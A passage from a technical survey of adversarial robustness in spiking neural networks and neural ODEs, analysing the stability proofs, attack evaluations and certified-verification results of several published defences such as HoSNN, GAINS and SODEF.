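The threshold rises when the potential is above the reference and falls when it is below. Training fits a separate non-negative speed $\theta$ for each neuron along with the weights. The loss has no added penalty, and the thresholds keep adapting after training.

The error $e$ uses an average over all training images as its reference, because the clean potential for a given image is unknown when the network runs. An unaltered picture of a cat therefore produces a nonzero error in any neuron that responds to cats more than to other objects. The rule counteracts these deviations as well as those caused by an attack, so training has to find values of $\theta$ that suppress attacks without erasing the differences between classes.

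The stability analysis starts from a LIF neuron in continuous time with time constant $\tau$, input current $I$ and a reset that subtracts the threshold. Geng and Li replace the individual spikes with a constant average firing rate $r$. Subtracting the averaged equation for the reference then gives

$$\tau \frac{de}{dt} = -e + \Delta I - \tau\big(r V_{th}(t) - r^* V_{th}^*\big),$$

where $\Delta I$ is the difference between the current input and its average over the training set, and $r^*$ and $V_{th}^*$ are the firing rate and fixed threshold of the reference network. Differentiating once more and inserting the threshold rule gives

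$$\tau \frac{d^2e}{dt^2} + \frac{de}{dt} + r\tau\theta\, e = \frac{d\,\Delta I}{dt}.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The threshold rule adds the spring term, which an ordinary LIF neuron lacks. Without a disturbance, the solutions decay at rates given by the roots of $\tau s^2 + s + r\tau\theta = 0$, which both have negative real parts whenever $r$, $\tau$ and $\theta$ are positive. A bounded disturbance on the right-hand side therefore produces a bounded error. Geng and Li call this bounded-input bounded-output stability.

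The comparison with an ordinary neuron depends on treating the rate of change of the input difference, $d\Delta I/dt$, as the disturbance. A limit on that rate still allows $\Delta I$ to grow forever, and an ordinary neuron's error then grows too. If $\Delta I$ is bounded, the first-order equation shows that the leak also keeps the error bounded in an ordinary neuron with a fixed threshold. In a network with finite weights and limited firing rates, $\Delta I$ is always bounded.

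The same issue affects their result on noise. Geng and Li model $\Delta I$ as a Wiener process, a continuous random walk whose variance grows in proportion to time. The mean squared error of an ordinary neuron then also grows in proportion to time, while that of an adaptive neuron levels off at $\tau\sigma^2/(2r\theta)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the noise. An attack on a static image, by contrast, is chosen rather than random, and in the first layer of a directly coded network it adds the same current at every step.

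The spring equation does predict an advantage against a constant disturbance, since the error eventually returns to zero. But the slowest part of the response decays no faster than $e^{-t/(2\tau)}$. The experiments use $\tau = 5$ and five time steps, after which this factor is still 0.61.

A more serious problem is that the analysis assumes a constant firing rate, although raising the threshold makes a neuron fire less often. Take a single neuron with $\tau = 5$ and a constant input of 2. With a threshold of 1, it fires 0.289 times per unit of time, and its average potential is 0.56. If the threshold rises to 1.2, the firing rate drops to 0.218 and the average potential rises to 0.69. The theory keeps the rate at 0.289 and so predicts that the average potential falls to 0.27. The feedback therefore has the wrong sign for this neuron. A potential above the reference raises the threshold, which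 raises the potential further, until the neuron stops firing.

The stability proof therefore doesn't apply to the actual spiking neuron. The method could still work because raising an overactive neuron's threshold makes it send fewer spikes, which reduces the disturbance that reaches the next layer. One of Geng and Li's measurements fits this explanation. They adversarially trained an ordinary SNN and a HoSNN, then fed both of them images altered by a 7-step PGD attack on another network. The currents that each layer's spikes produce in the next layer changed less in the HoSNN, which classified 76.62% of the images correctly, compared with 46.97% for the ordinary SNN. However, the attacked network was itself an ordinary SNN, so the images may have been more effective against the ordinary SNN than against the HoSNN.

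The main CIFAR-10 results come from attacks on the network itself with $\epsilon = 8/255$. The adversarial training uses FGSM with $\epsilon = 2/255$.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 40-step PGD | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIF, clean images | 92.47% | 20.86% | 0.54% | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| HoSNN, clean images | 92.43% | 54.76% | 15.32% | 10.74% | 10.35% |
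| LIF, adversarial | 91.87% | 37.93% | 12.42% | 10.63% | 8.23% |
| HoSNN, adversarial | 90.00% | 63.98% | 43.33% | 40.02% | 38.89% |

The abstract reports an increase from 0.54% to 43.33%, which compares an ordinary network without adversarial training to a HoSNN with it. When both networks are adversarially trained, the increase is from 12.42% to 43.33%, still far more than either potential penalty achieves. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding increase is from 8.82% to 16.66%. HoSNN is also the only one of these methods that gives noticeable accuracy under PGD without adversarial training. Such a large effect from a change to the neuron could mean that the neuron is robust, or that the attack has trouble finding perturbations that would cause misclassification.

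### Why an attack can look weak

Gradient obfuscation occurs when a defence makes an attack's gradients less useful without making the network more robust. Geng and Li check for it with a standard list of five warning signs. They find that PGD is stronger than FGSM, that attacking the network directly works better than transferring images from another network, and that accuracy falls as $\epsilon$ grows and approaches zero for very large perturbations. They didn't run the remaining test, which checks whether random sampling finds adversarial images that the gradient attack misses, arguing that the gradient attacks already work.

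These checks can expose a defence that blocks gradients completely. They are less suited to detecting a surrogate gradient that is only partly misleading, since an attack using one also gets stronger with more steps and a larger $\epsilon$. Geng and Li use the same surrogate for training and attack, and argue that smooth training shows the gradients are sound. But a surrogate that works well in training can still produce a weak attack. HoSNN adds another uncertainty because its thresholds depend on the image. The paper says that the attacker knows every threshold value and uses it in the gradient, but doesn't say whether the gradient also accounts for the rule that changes the thresholds.

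A surrogate can mislead an attack, as the triangular one that Ding and colleagues use for both training and attack shows. With a threshold of 1, its slope is 1 at the threshold and falls linearly to zero at potentials of 0 and 2. Suppose that an attack can move each potential in a layer by at most 0.05, and that two neurons lie 0.01 below the threshold while 100 lie 0.5 below it. The attack can change the output of only the first two. The surrogate gives each of those a slope of 0.99, but it gives each of the other 100 a slope of 0.5, or 50 in total. If the two groups contribute gradients of opposite sign at a pixel, the attack will probably change the pixel in the direction set by the 100 neurons whose output it can't change.

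Adversarial training with the same surrogate can make this worse. The network learns to resist the images found with that surrogate's gradient, and the test then searches for new images with the same gradient, although an attacker could choose another surrogate. In *Attacking the Spike*, the least effective surrogate differed between experiments, so none could safely be ruled out in advance. Özdenizci and Legenstein therefore use an attack with several surrogates, an approach that Schmolli and colleagues later extended.

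Other attacks don't use the usual backward pass. Rate gradient approximation, which Tong Bu and colleagues proposed in 2023, computes gradients from average firing rates, and a 2024 attack by Zecheng Hao and colleagues combines rates with spike timing. Neither rate-based nor surrogate gradients always produce the stronger attack. One of Özdenizci and Legenstein's networks kept 26.51% accuracy under 20-step PGD with the rate-based gradient, but only 19.65% under the same attack with several surrogates. Schmolli and colleagues therefore use both on Tiny ImageNet and add the gradient-free Square Attack. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the surrogate to the membrane potentials, for cases where the attacker doesn't know which surrogate was used in training.

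The studies of the two potential penalties and HoSNN report no attack that uses several surrogates. The strongest check on the penalties is AutoAttack in the experiments of Lai and colleagues, because it includes Square Attack. Those experiments also cast further doubt on the weight penalty from SNN-RAT. Across two networks, two CIFAR datasets and three choices of potential penalty, adding the weight penalty raises accuracy under 7-step PGD in 10 of 12 cases but lowers it under AutoAttack in 11, even though the networks with the weight penalty were trained against a slightly stronger attack. For WRN16 on CIFAR-10 without a potential penalty, accuracy rises from 33.00% to 40.29% under PGD but falls from 19.46% to 11.16% under AutoAttack. On Tiny ImageNet, the weight penalty improves accuracy under AutoAttack in all six comparisons, though the results for that dataset include the impossible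 figures noted above.

Surrogate gradients only partly explain the gap between PGD and AutoAttack. In the same experiments, the accuracy of an adversarially trained conventional VGG11, which has exact gradients, drops from 35.84% under 7-step PGD to 20.42% under AutoAttack. Measuring how much surrogate gradients contribute would require running the gradient-free part of AutoAttack on its own, on both spiking and conventional networks.

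## How far a perturbation can grow in a neural ODE

A neural ODE has no firing threshold, so a small enough change in its starting state always produces a small change in its final state. How much the change grows or shrinks depends on the vector field $f$ and the running time $T$. Of the two standard bounds on this growth, only one can show that a perturbation shrinks.

### Two exponential bounds

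Let $h_a$ be the trajectory that starts from the clean image's features and $h_b$ the one that starts from the attacked image's. Write $\Delta = h_b - h_a$, and let $\|\Delta(0)\| = \varepsilon$. The difference changes at the rate $f(h_b) - f(h_a)$. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\Delta\| \;\le\; \|f(h_b) - f(h_a)\| \;\le\; L\,\|\Delta\|.$$

It follows that $\|\Delta\|e^{-Lt}$ never increases, because its derivative is never positive. This gives Grönwall's bound:

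$$\|\Delta(T)\| \le \varepsilon\, e^{LT}.$$

The first inequality allows for the worst case, in which the two states move directly apart. Differentiating the squared distance instead takes the direction of motion into account:

$$\frac12\frac{d}{dt}\|\Delta\|^2 = \langle f(h_b) - f(h_a),\, \Delta\rangle \;\le\; \mu\,\|\Delta\|^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|\Delta(T)\| \le \varepsilon\, e^{\mu T}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the one-sided Lipschitz constant, the smallest number for which the inequality holds for every pair of states. It never exceeds $L$, and it can be negative. The two toy equations have the same $L$, but $\mu$ is $-1$ for $dh/dt = -h$ and $1$ for $dh/dt = h$. A negative $\mu$ means the system is contracting, with $C = 1$ and rate $-\mu$.

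For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $T = 1$, Grönwall's bound with $L = 3$ is 2.01, while the sharper bound with $\mu = -1$ is 0.037. Both can apply to the same system, for example

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = Ah, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -\sqrt8 \\ \sqrt8 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The system's trajectories spiral inwards. Most of the motion is rotation, which raises the Lipschitz constant $L$ to 3 but doesn't change the distance between two states. The true final distance is 0.037, so Grönwall's bound is about 55 times too large.

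### Computing μ for a one-layer vector field

For a linear field $Ah$, $\mu$ is the logarithmic norm of $A$, which is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part $(A + A^\top)/2$. In the example, the symmetric part is $-I$, so $\mu = -1$.

Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024), in *Contractivity of neural ODEs*, extend the calculation to a field with one layer of neurons, $f(h) = \sigma(Ah + b)$. Its matrix of derivatives is $DA$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the slope of the activation function $\sigma$ at each neuron. The slopes change with the state, so a bound for all states has to allow for every combination. If they lie between $m$ and 1,

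$$\mu \;\le\; \mu^* = \max_{m \le D_{ii} \le 1} \lambda_{\max}\!\left(\frac{DA + A^\top D}{2}\right).$$

The activation function can turn contraction into growth. With the matrix $A$ above and $m = 0.1$, suppose the first neuron has slope 1 and the second has slope 0.1. The two rotation terms no longer cancel in the symmetric part, and the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part rises from $-1$ to $0.8$. The bound on a perturbation of 0.1 increases from 0.037 to 0.22.

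If the activation function's slope can be zero, as with ReLU, $\mu^*$ cannot be negative, because setting every slope to zero gives an eigenvalue of zero. The same applies to functions such as tanh, whose slope comes arbitrarily close to zero. Guaranteeing contraction for this kind of field therefore requires an activation function whose slope stays above some positive number.

The worst combination of slopes is hard to find. The largest eigenvalue is a convex function of $D$, so its maximum occurs where every slope is either $m$ or 1. With 64 neurons, there are $2^{64}$ such combinations (about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$). Instead of checking them all, Guglielmi and colleagues adjust the slopes step by step in the direction that raises the eigenvalue. This search can stop at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. The computed $\mu^*$ is then too small, and the bound may fail. *Improving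 the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-neuron example with two local maxima.

A cruder test avoids the search. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, use Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds eigenvalues by comparing each diagonal entry with the rest of its row. For slopes between $m$ and 1, the field is contracting if every diagonal weight is negative and

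$$2m\,|A_{ii}| \;>\; \rho + \sum_{j\ne i}\big(|A_{ij}| + |A_{ji}|\big) \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

Each neuron must damp itself more strongly than its connections to the others can amplify a difference. This condition is demanding, since with 64 neurons, $m = 0.1$ and off-diagonal weights of size 0.05, every diagonal weight must be below $-31.5$. Zakwan and colleagues state that distances then shrink at rate $\rho$, but the guaranteed rate is $\rho/2$, because their condition limits $DA + A^\top D$, which is twice the symmetric part of $DA$. For example, for $dh/dt = -h$ the corresponding condition holds for any $\rho$ below 2, but distances shrink at rate 1.

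The logarithmic norm is easy to calculate if distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. It is the largest value of $A_{ii} + \sum_{j\ne i}|A_{ij}|$ over all rows. The slopes only rescale rows, so if this value is negative for every row of $A$, it remains negative for every $DA$ with positive slopes. *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (2026) shows how to use networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant to build vector fields that contract in this norm or in the sum of absolute differences. These fields need no contraction penalty during training.

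It might seem simpler to require that $DA$ have only eigenvalues with negative real parts. Guglielmi and colleagues point out that this isn't enough, because $D$ changes along the trajectory and a system can be unstable even if its eigenvalues are negative at every moment. Even with a constant matrix, differences can grow before they decay. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

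has both eigenvalues equal to $-1$, but a difference of 0.1 in the second coordinate grows to 0.37 by time 1.

### Contraction and accuracy

The bound $\varepsilon e^{\mu T}$ also applies to the distance between the features of two images from different classes. With $\mu = -1$ and $T = 1$, features that start at distance 1 end no more than 0.37 apart. The final layer can use larger weights to restore the gap between the images' scores, but those weights amplify the perturbation by the same factor. A contracting field helps only if it shrinks perturbations more than it shrinks the differences between classes, and a single value of $\mu$ for all directions doesn't show whether it does.

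Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, object similarly to methods that force every state towards an equilibrium. They also criticize contraction methods for treating stability separately from classification. In the experiments in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025), classifiers trained without a constraint had a positive $\mu^*$, which suggests that some expansion helps separate classes.

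Zakwan and colleagues acknowledge that contraction may limit what a network can represent. They expect this limitation to be manageable because the network runs for a finite time and the user can choose the contraction rate. Their main penalty is also weaker than the theorem's condition. It uses the vector field's derivatives to penalize violations only at states that the training images pass through. This encourages contraction near those states but does not guarantee it within any particular distance of them.

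A second penalty acts directly on the weights and avoids computing derivatives. For a convolutional layer with 3×3 filters, the diagonal weights are the centre entries of the filters that connect each channel to itself. Sums of absolute filter entries bound the remaining terms, which avoids building the full weight matrix. Zakwan and colleagues report that, compared with an ordinary neural ODE, the penalties improved average test accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST by up to 34% under noise and 30% under adversarial attacks.

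### Changing the weights as little as possible

De Marinis and colleagues allow some expansion but limit it. They first train an ordinary classifier whose neural ODE has 64 neurons and runs for $T = 1$. They then look for the smallest change to $A$, measured by the sum of squared changes to its entries, that lowers $\mu^*$ to a chosen target. An inner loop finds the best change of a given size, and an outer loop adjusts the size until $\mu^*$ reaches the target. Finally, they freeze the new matrix and retrain the other parameters.

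For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a linear encoder $A_1$ comes before the ODE and a final layer $W$ after it, so the change in the scores satisfies

$$\|\Delta y\| \;\le\; \|W\|\; e^{\mu^* T}\,\|A_1\|\;\|\Delta x\|.$$

During retraining they set $\|W\|$ to 1 and hold $\|A_1\|$ at its earlier value. Otherwise, these layers could grow and undo the stabilization.

The table gives accuracy under FGSM. The last column shows results for a competing design with the vector field $-A^\top\sigma(Ah+b)$. Its Jacobian is $-A^\top D A$, which has no positive eigenvalues, so the distance between two solutions never grows, whatever the weights.

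| Dataset and attack size | No constraint | Smallest weight change | Never expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 97.67% | 97.72% | 90.20% |
| MNIST, 0.04 | 74.70% | 90.33% | 81.08% |
| MNIST, 0.12 | 6.20% | 46.89% | 43.72% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 74.62% | 76.23% | 75.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.006 | 32.11% | 47.27% | 41.03% |

Ruling out expansion lowers clean accuracy by more than 7 points on MNIST but does not lower it on CIFAR-10. The architecture may explain the difference. The ODE is the only nonlinear part before the scores in the MNIST network, unlike in the CIFAR-10 network, whose three convolutional layers can separate the classes before the ODE.

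These results are weak evidence of robustness. The only attacks used, FGSM and its L2 counterpart, each take a single step. The largest attack on CIFAR-10, 0.006, is about 1.5 of 255 brightness levels, compared with the usual eight. De Marinis and colleagues use cross-validation on the training images to choose a separate target for $\mu^*$ for each attack size. The 97.72% and 46.89% on MNIST may therefore come from different networks, whereas a real defence has to use one network against attacks of unknown size. De Marinis and colleagues don't compare the bound with the gaps between class scores, so there is no certified accuracy.

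The method roughly doubles training time. Finding the new matrix takes seconds for 64 neurons and several minutes for 1,000.

### Bounds for ordinary layers

In an ordinary feedforward network, the corresponding bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which often grows quickly with depth. Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to replace it with a bound that doesn't depend on depth. They treat each layer as a control system and ask that any change $\Delta u$ in its input and the resulting change $\Delta y$ in its output satisfy

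$$\Delta u^\top \Delta y \;\ge\; \delta\,\|\Delta y\|^2 + \nu\,\|\Delta u\|^2.$$

This is a form of passivity, a condition that control engineers use because passive systems remain stable when connected in certain ways. By the paper's Theorem 3, a layer meets the condition if its spectral norm is at most $1/\delta^2 + 2|\nu|/\delta$. Another theorem combines the layers, and by a corollary, an attack of L2 norm $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{1/\delta^2 + 2\nu/\delta}$, where $\delta$ and $\nu$ now describe the whole network.

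Theorem 3 is false. A layer whose weights are all zero meets any limit on the spectral norm, but its output never changes, so for positive $\nu$ passivity would require $0 \ge \nu\|\Delta u\|^2$, which fails for any nonzero $\Delta u$. The proof derives a weaker inequality from passivity and then wrongly assumes the converse. The product $\Delta u^\top\Delta y$ is also defined only if a layer has as many outputs as inputs, but the paper's MNIST network maps 784 pixels to 10 classes.

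The step that combines the layers requires a certain matrix to be diagonally dominant. In the simplest version, this means that each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. In the worked example, the first row has 0.03 on the diagonal, and the absolute values of its other entries add up to 1. No rescaling that the definition allows can make this matrix diagonally dominant, because it isn't positive definite.

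Rahnama and colleagues' measurements also contradict the corollary. For a network with $\delta = 0.89$ and $\nu = 0.28$, PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ changed the output by 0.244 on average, which exceeds the corollary's bound of 0.138. They list the bound as 0.435, apparently because they took the square root of $\varepsilon$ as well as of the constant.

Limiting the spectral norms still reduced the average change, which was 1.233 without the limit. The ordinary product bound also remains valid. If each of the three layers stays within its limit of 1.83, the output changes by at most $1.83^3 \times 0.1 = 0.61$. On ImageNet, the method raised a residual network's accuracy from 57% to 61% under a single-step attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

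### Enclosing every reachable state

The exponential bounds apply one growth rate to every starting state. Reachability analysis instead starts from all the states that an attack within a given limit can produce and computes a region that must contain every possible final state. If the correct class has the highest score throughout that region, no attack within the limit can succeed.

The simplest region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, but a box can grow even when the true set of states shrinks. For example, a solver for $dh/dt = -h$ may replace $h$ with $h - 0.1h$ at each step. Each step multiplies the width of the true set by 0.9, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $h$ as independent and multiplies the width of the box by 1.1. After ten steps, the box is 2.59 times its original width, while the true set is 0.35 times that width. Linear bounds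 avoid this by expressing each limit as a linear function of the starting state, which lets the two terms combine.

Most neural ODEs use adaptive solvers, which also make the growth of a perturbation harder to bound because the step size depends on the state. At each step, the solver computes two approximations of different accuracy and uses their difference to estimate the error. If the estimated error is too large, the solver repeats the step with a smaller step size, and if it is small, the solver lengthens the next step. A set of starting states can therefore lead to infinitely many sequences of step sizes, each of which is a different computation.

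In *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023) introduce GAINS, a framework that restricts how the solver changes its step size. After each step, the solver can only multiply the step size by a fixed whole number such as 2, keep it, or divide it by that number and repeat the step. The first step size is a fixed average from training, so it doesn't depend on the input image. With a factor of 2, the solver needs at most about twice as many steps as an ordinary adaptive solver.

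There are now finitely many sequences, but their number can still grow exponentially with the running time. GAINS merges computations that reach the same time with the same step size. In an example that runs from time 0 to 1, the first step size is 1/2. The error estimate for the set of states is too uncertain to decide whether to accept the step, so GAINS follows both possibilities:

- If the solver accepts the step, it moves to time 1/2 and keeps the step size of 1/2.
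- If it rejects the step, it stays at time 0 and tries again with a step size of 1/4. It might then reach time 1/4 with a step size of either 1/4 or 1/2.

When two paths meet, GAINS encloses both sets of states in one box. The number of solver steps to analyse then grows roughly with the square of the running time. For tighter results, GAINS also traces linear bounds back from the scores to the starting state. If two paths give different upper bounds $u_1$ and $u_2$, it rewrites their maximum as $u_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 - u_1)$, which existing verification methods can bound efficiently.

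Zeqiri and colleagues also use the boxes during training to make the network easy to enclose. Their MNIST classifier has two convolutional layers and a neural ODE. The table gives averages over three runs on the first 1,000 test images, for attacks that can change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$.

| Training | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8% | 23.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
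| Adversarial | 99.2% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GAINS, trained with ε = 0.11 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 0.2% |
| GAINS, trained with ε = 0.22 | 91.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 79.7% |

The true robust accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.1$ lies between 89.0% and 91.5% for the network in the third row, but could be anywhere from 0% to 95.4% for the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network may well be robust, but the enclosures are too loose to prove it. Certified training lowers clean accuracy by 3.7 points compared with adversarial training. The drop is larger on Fashion-MNIST, where clean accuracy falls from 80.9% to 75.1% and certified accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.1$ reaches 62.5%.

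According to Zeqiri and colleagues, earlier methods either ignored the solver or didn't scale. In 2022, Lopez and colleagues analysed the differential equation alone and handled nonlinear systems only below ten dimensions. A 2021 method by Grunbacher and colleagues gives enclosures that hold with high probability, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. If the solver uses a fixed step size, one can write out its steps as the layers of an ordinary network and apply standard verification tools.

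*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves limits on exact methods, even for piecewise-linear vector fields in only five dimensions. The problem is to decide whether a discretized trajectory from a given starting region can enter a given target region. With a fixed number of steps, this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in less than exponential time. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case.

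GAINS can run in polynomial time without contradicting the theorem because it may fail to certify an image even if the network is robust there. The theorem also concerns the worst case over all such vector fields, so it doesn't show that the networks people train are hard to verify. *Iterated Narrow Networks* still offers it as an explanation for why exact verifiers slow down so much as the integration time increases.

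### From the equation to the program

The bound $\varepsilon e^{\mu T}$ doesn't include the solver's error. De Marinis and colleagues assume that the solver preserves stability. Guglielmi and colleagues write that the stability of the equation and that of its discretized version are "strongly related" when the steps are small. Zakwan and colleagues train with the forward Euler method, which replaces $h$ with $h + s f(h)$ at each step of size $s$.

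For forward Euler, a short calculation shows how small the steps must be. Expanding the square of the new difference gives

$$\|\Delta + s\,(f(h_b) - f(h_a))\|^2 \;\le\; (1 + 2s\mu + s^2L^2)\,\|\Delta\|^2.$$

The differential equation contracts whenever $\mu$ is negative, but this bound guarantees that Euler's method does so only if $s < -2\mu/L^2$. The Lipschitz constant matters again. With $\mu = -1$ and $L = 3$, the limit is 2/9, so a run to time 1 needs at least five equal steps. For the spiral from the beginning of this section the inequality is exact, and a starting difference of 0.1 gives the following results:

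| Euler steps | Final difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.283 |
| 2 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.113 |
| 10 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.038 |
| Exact solution | 0.037 |

With four steps or fewer, the program amplifies a perturbation that the equation shrinks. Strong damping makes this worse. In the 64-neuron example, Gershgorin's condition required a diagonal weight of about $-32$. If a neuron with a diagonal weight of $-32$ has slope 1 and its other weights are negligible, each Euler step multiplies a difference by $1 - 32s$. With ten steps, $s = 0.1$ and the factor is $-2.2$, so the difference more than doubles in size at each step. A contraction proof for a network with fixed Euler steps should therefore use the Euler inequality instead of the exponential bound.

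Adaptive solvers need a different argument, since the clean and attacked runs may use different steps. If each run ends within $\eta$ of its exact solution, their final difference is at most $\varepsilon e^{\mu T} + 2\eta$. But the user's tolerance applies to an estimate of the error in each step, and doesn't give a proven value for $\eta$.

An attacker can also influence the solver directly. Zeqiri and colleagues tried to alter MNIST images so that their solver would choose a different sequence of step sizes. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, they succeeded for 98.9% of images on the ordinarily trained network and for 73.4% on the GAINS network trained with $\epsilon = 0.11$.

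The solver may account for some of the robustness that early studies attributed to neural ODEs themselves. Yan and colleagues argued in 2020 that these networks are naturally robust because trajectories can't cross, which keeps each trajectory between its neighbours. This holds only in one dimension, because in higher dimensions trajectories can pass around each other. According to Zeqiri and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found in the same year that the apparent robustness occurred only with adaptive solvers and might be partly or entirely due to gradient obfuscation.

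GAINS analyses the solver's steps, which avoids the mismatch between the differential equation and the program that solves it. Its certificates therefore apply only to that solver with those settings, and changing the error tolerance or the integration method requires recomputing them.

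## Pulling features to stable equilibrium points

Contraction draws different classes together. A network can avoid this if its vector field has many stable equilibrium points and it is trained so that each image's features start near one of them. If an attack shifts the features slightly, the flow should carry them back toward that point. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduced a network based on this idea, called SODEF.

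Kang and colleagues compare SODEF mainly with TisODE, which Yan and colleagues proposed in 2020. TisODE adds a penalty that pushes the vector field towards zero so that the state settles. Kang and colleagues object that a field that is zero everywhere satisfies this penalty perfectly but passes every perturbation on unchanged. SODEF therefore also controls how the field changes near points where the field is small.

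### How SODEF works

A convolutional network, usually pretrained, turns the image into a starting state $h(0)$. A neural ODE whose vector field $f$ has two fully connected layers evolves this state until time $T$, which is 5 in most experiments. A fixed linear layer then converts $h(T)$ into class scores.

Near an equilibrium $h^*$, the vector field is approximately $J(h - h^*)$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $h^*$. A small displacement $\delta$ then follows $d\delta/dt = J\delta$, and it dies out if every eigenvalue of $J$ has a negative real part. Eigenvalues are expensive to compute for a large matrix, so Kang and colleagues use a condition on the entries that guarantees the same thing. Every diagonal entry must be negative, and its absolute value must exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. They approximate this condition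 with penalties in the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE} + \alpha_1\|f(h(0))\| + \alpha_2\exp\Big(\sum_i J_{ii}\Big) + \alpha_3\exp\Big(\sum_i\Big(-|J_{ii}| + \sum_{j\ne i}|J_{ij}|\Big)\Big)$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian at $h(0)$, $\alpha_1$ is 1, and $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are 0.05. The first penalty makes $h(0)$ nearly an equilibrium. The second pushes the diagonal entries of $J$ down, and the third pushes each one to outweigh the rest of its row.

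Because the penalties sum over all the rows, they can be small even when one direction is unstable, if another is very stable. For example, a diagonal Jacobian with entries $-1$ and $-1$ is stable, while one with entries $-3$ and $1$ is unstable. The second penalty's exponential is $e^{-2}$ for both, but the third's is $e^{-2}$ for the stable matrix and $e^{-4}$ for the unstable one, so the loss is lower for the unstable matrix. Training doesn't seem to have led to this problem in practice. In Kang and colleagues' plot of a trained SODEF, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, whereas many of those of an ordinary neural ODE have positive ones.

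The rows of the final layer are unit vectors that point as far apart as possible. For $k$ classes, the lowest cosine that all pairs can share is $-1/(k-1)$, which gives an angle of 120° for three classes, 96° for ten and 90.6° for 100. Since the layer is fixed, the rest of the network has to learn to map each class to its assigned direction, which should keep the equilibria of different classes apart.

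### What linearization leaves open

The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies replacing $f$ with its linear approximation near an equilibrium. If no eigenvalue of $J$ has a real part of zero, the true flow near the equilibrium is a continuous distortion of the linear one. If all the real parts are negative, every state close enough to the equilibrium therefore converges to it.

The theorem doesn't say how large that neighbourhood is. Take the equation

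$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \frac{h^3}{r^2}.$$

Its derivative at the equilibrium $h = 0$ is $-1$ for every $r$, so the linearization is the same for $r = 10$ and $r = 0.001$, even though only states closer to zero than $r$ return to the equilibrium.

The condition on the rows could give the size of a region from which states return to the equilibrium. If it held in every row throughout a box with equal sides centred on the equilibrium, the largest coordinate difference from the equilibrium would shrink everywhere in the box, so every state in the box would return. However, Kang and colleagues apply their penalties only at the features of training images, and write that an exact bound on the perturbation is hard to obtain.

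The first penalty also slows the return to equilibrium, which is a problem because the running time is finite. A field that pulls a state back at rate $\beta$ has size $\beta$ at distance 1 from the equilibrium, so making the field small also makes the pull weak. Kang and colleagues' existence proof uses such a field, with $f(h) = -\beta(h - h^*)$ in the region of each class and $\beta$ as small as necessary. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $T = 5$, the flow removes only 5% of a perturbation.

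The analysis also doesn't cover the feature extractor, which can turn a small change in the image into a large change in $h(0)$. Kang and colleagues attacked the features directly with one FGSM step of size 0.5. Under this attack, SODEF had 59.9% accuracy, an ordinary neural ODE had 18.5%, and a network without an ODE had 0%. This suggests that the flow absorbs some changes in the features, but because the test bypasses the extractor, it doesn't show how far an attack on the image can move the features.

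The features of all possible images cannot all be stable equilibria, as Kang and colleagues prove. If $f$ were zero throughout a region, its derivatives there would also be zero, and nothing would pull a displaced state back. With a finite training set, a suitable field can make each training feature a stable equilibrium, but a new image's features will generally lie between the training features.

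### Boundaries between basins

The basin of an equilibrium is the set of states that eventually converge to it. If the equilibrium is stable, every state in its basin is surrounded by a small region that also belongs to the basin. Two or more such basins therefore cannot cover the whole space, because the states on the boundary between them belong to neither side. If a boundary state belonged to one basin, a small region around it would too, but that region would overlap the other basin.

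The simplest example with two stable equilibria is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = h - h^3.$$

The state moves to $1$ if it starts above zero and to $-1$ if it starts below. Zero is an unstable equilibrium and forms the boundary between these two regions. The table shows how three pairs of states evolve when the states in each pair start 0.1 apart.

| Starting states | Distance at time 1 | Distance at time 5 |
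|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.021 | 0.000007 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.165 | 0.0003 |
| −0.05 and 0.05 | 0.270 | 1.98 |

The first pair behaves as intended in SODEF. The states of the second pair lie in the same basin and eventually converge, but at time 1 they are farther apart than at the start. The third pair straddles the boundary, and the flow multiplies the difference between its states by almost 20.

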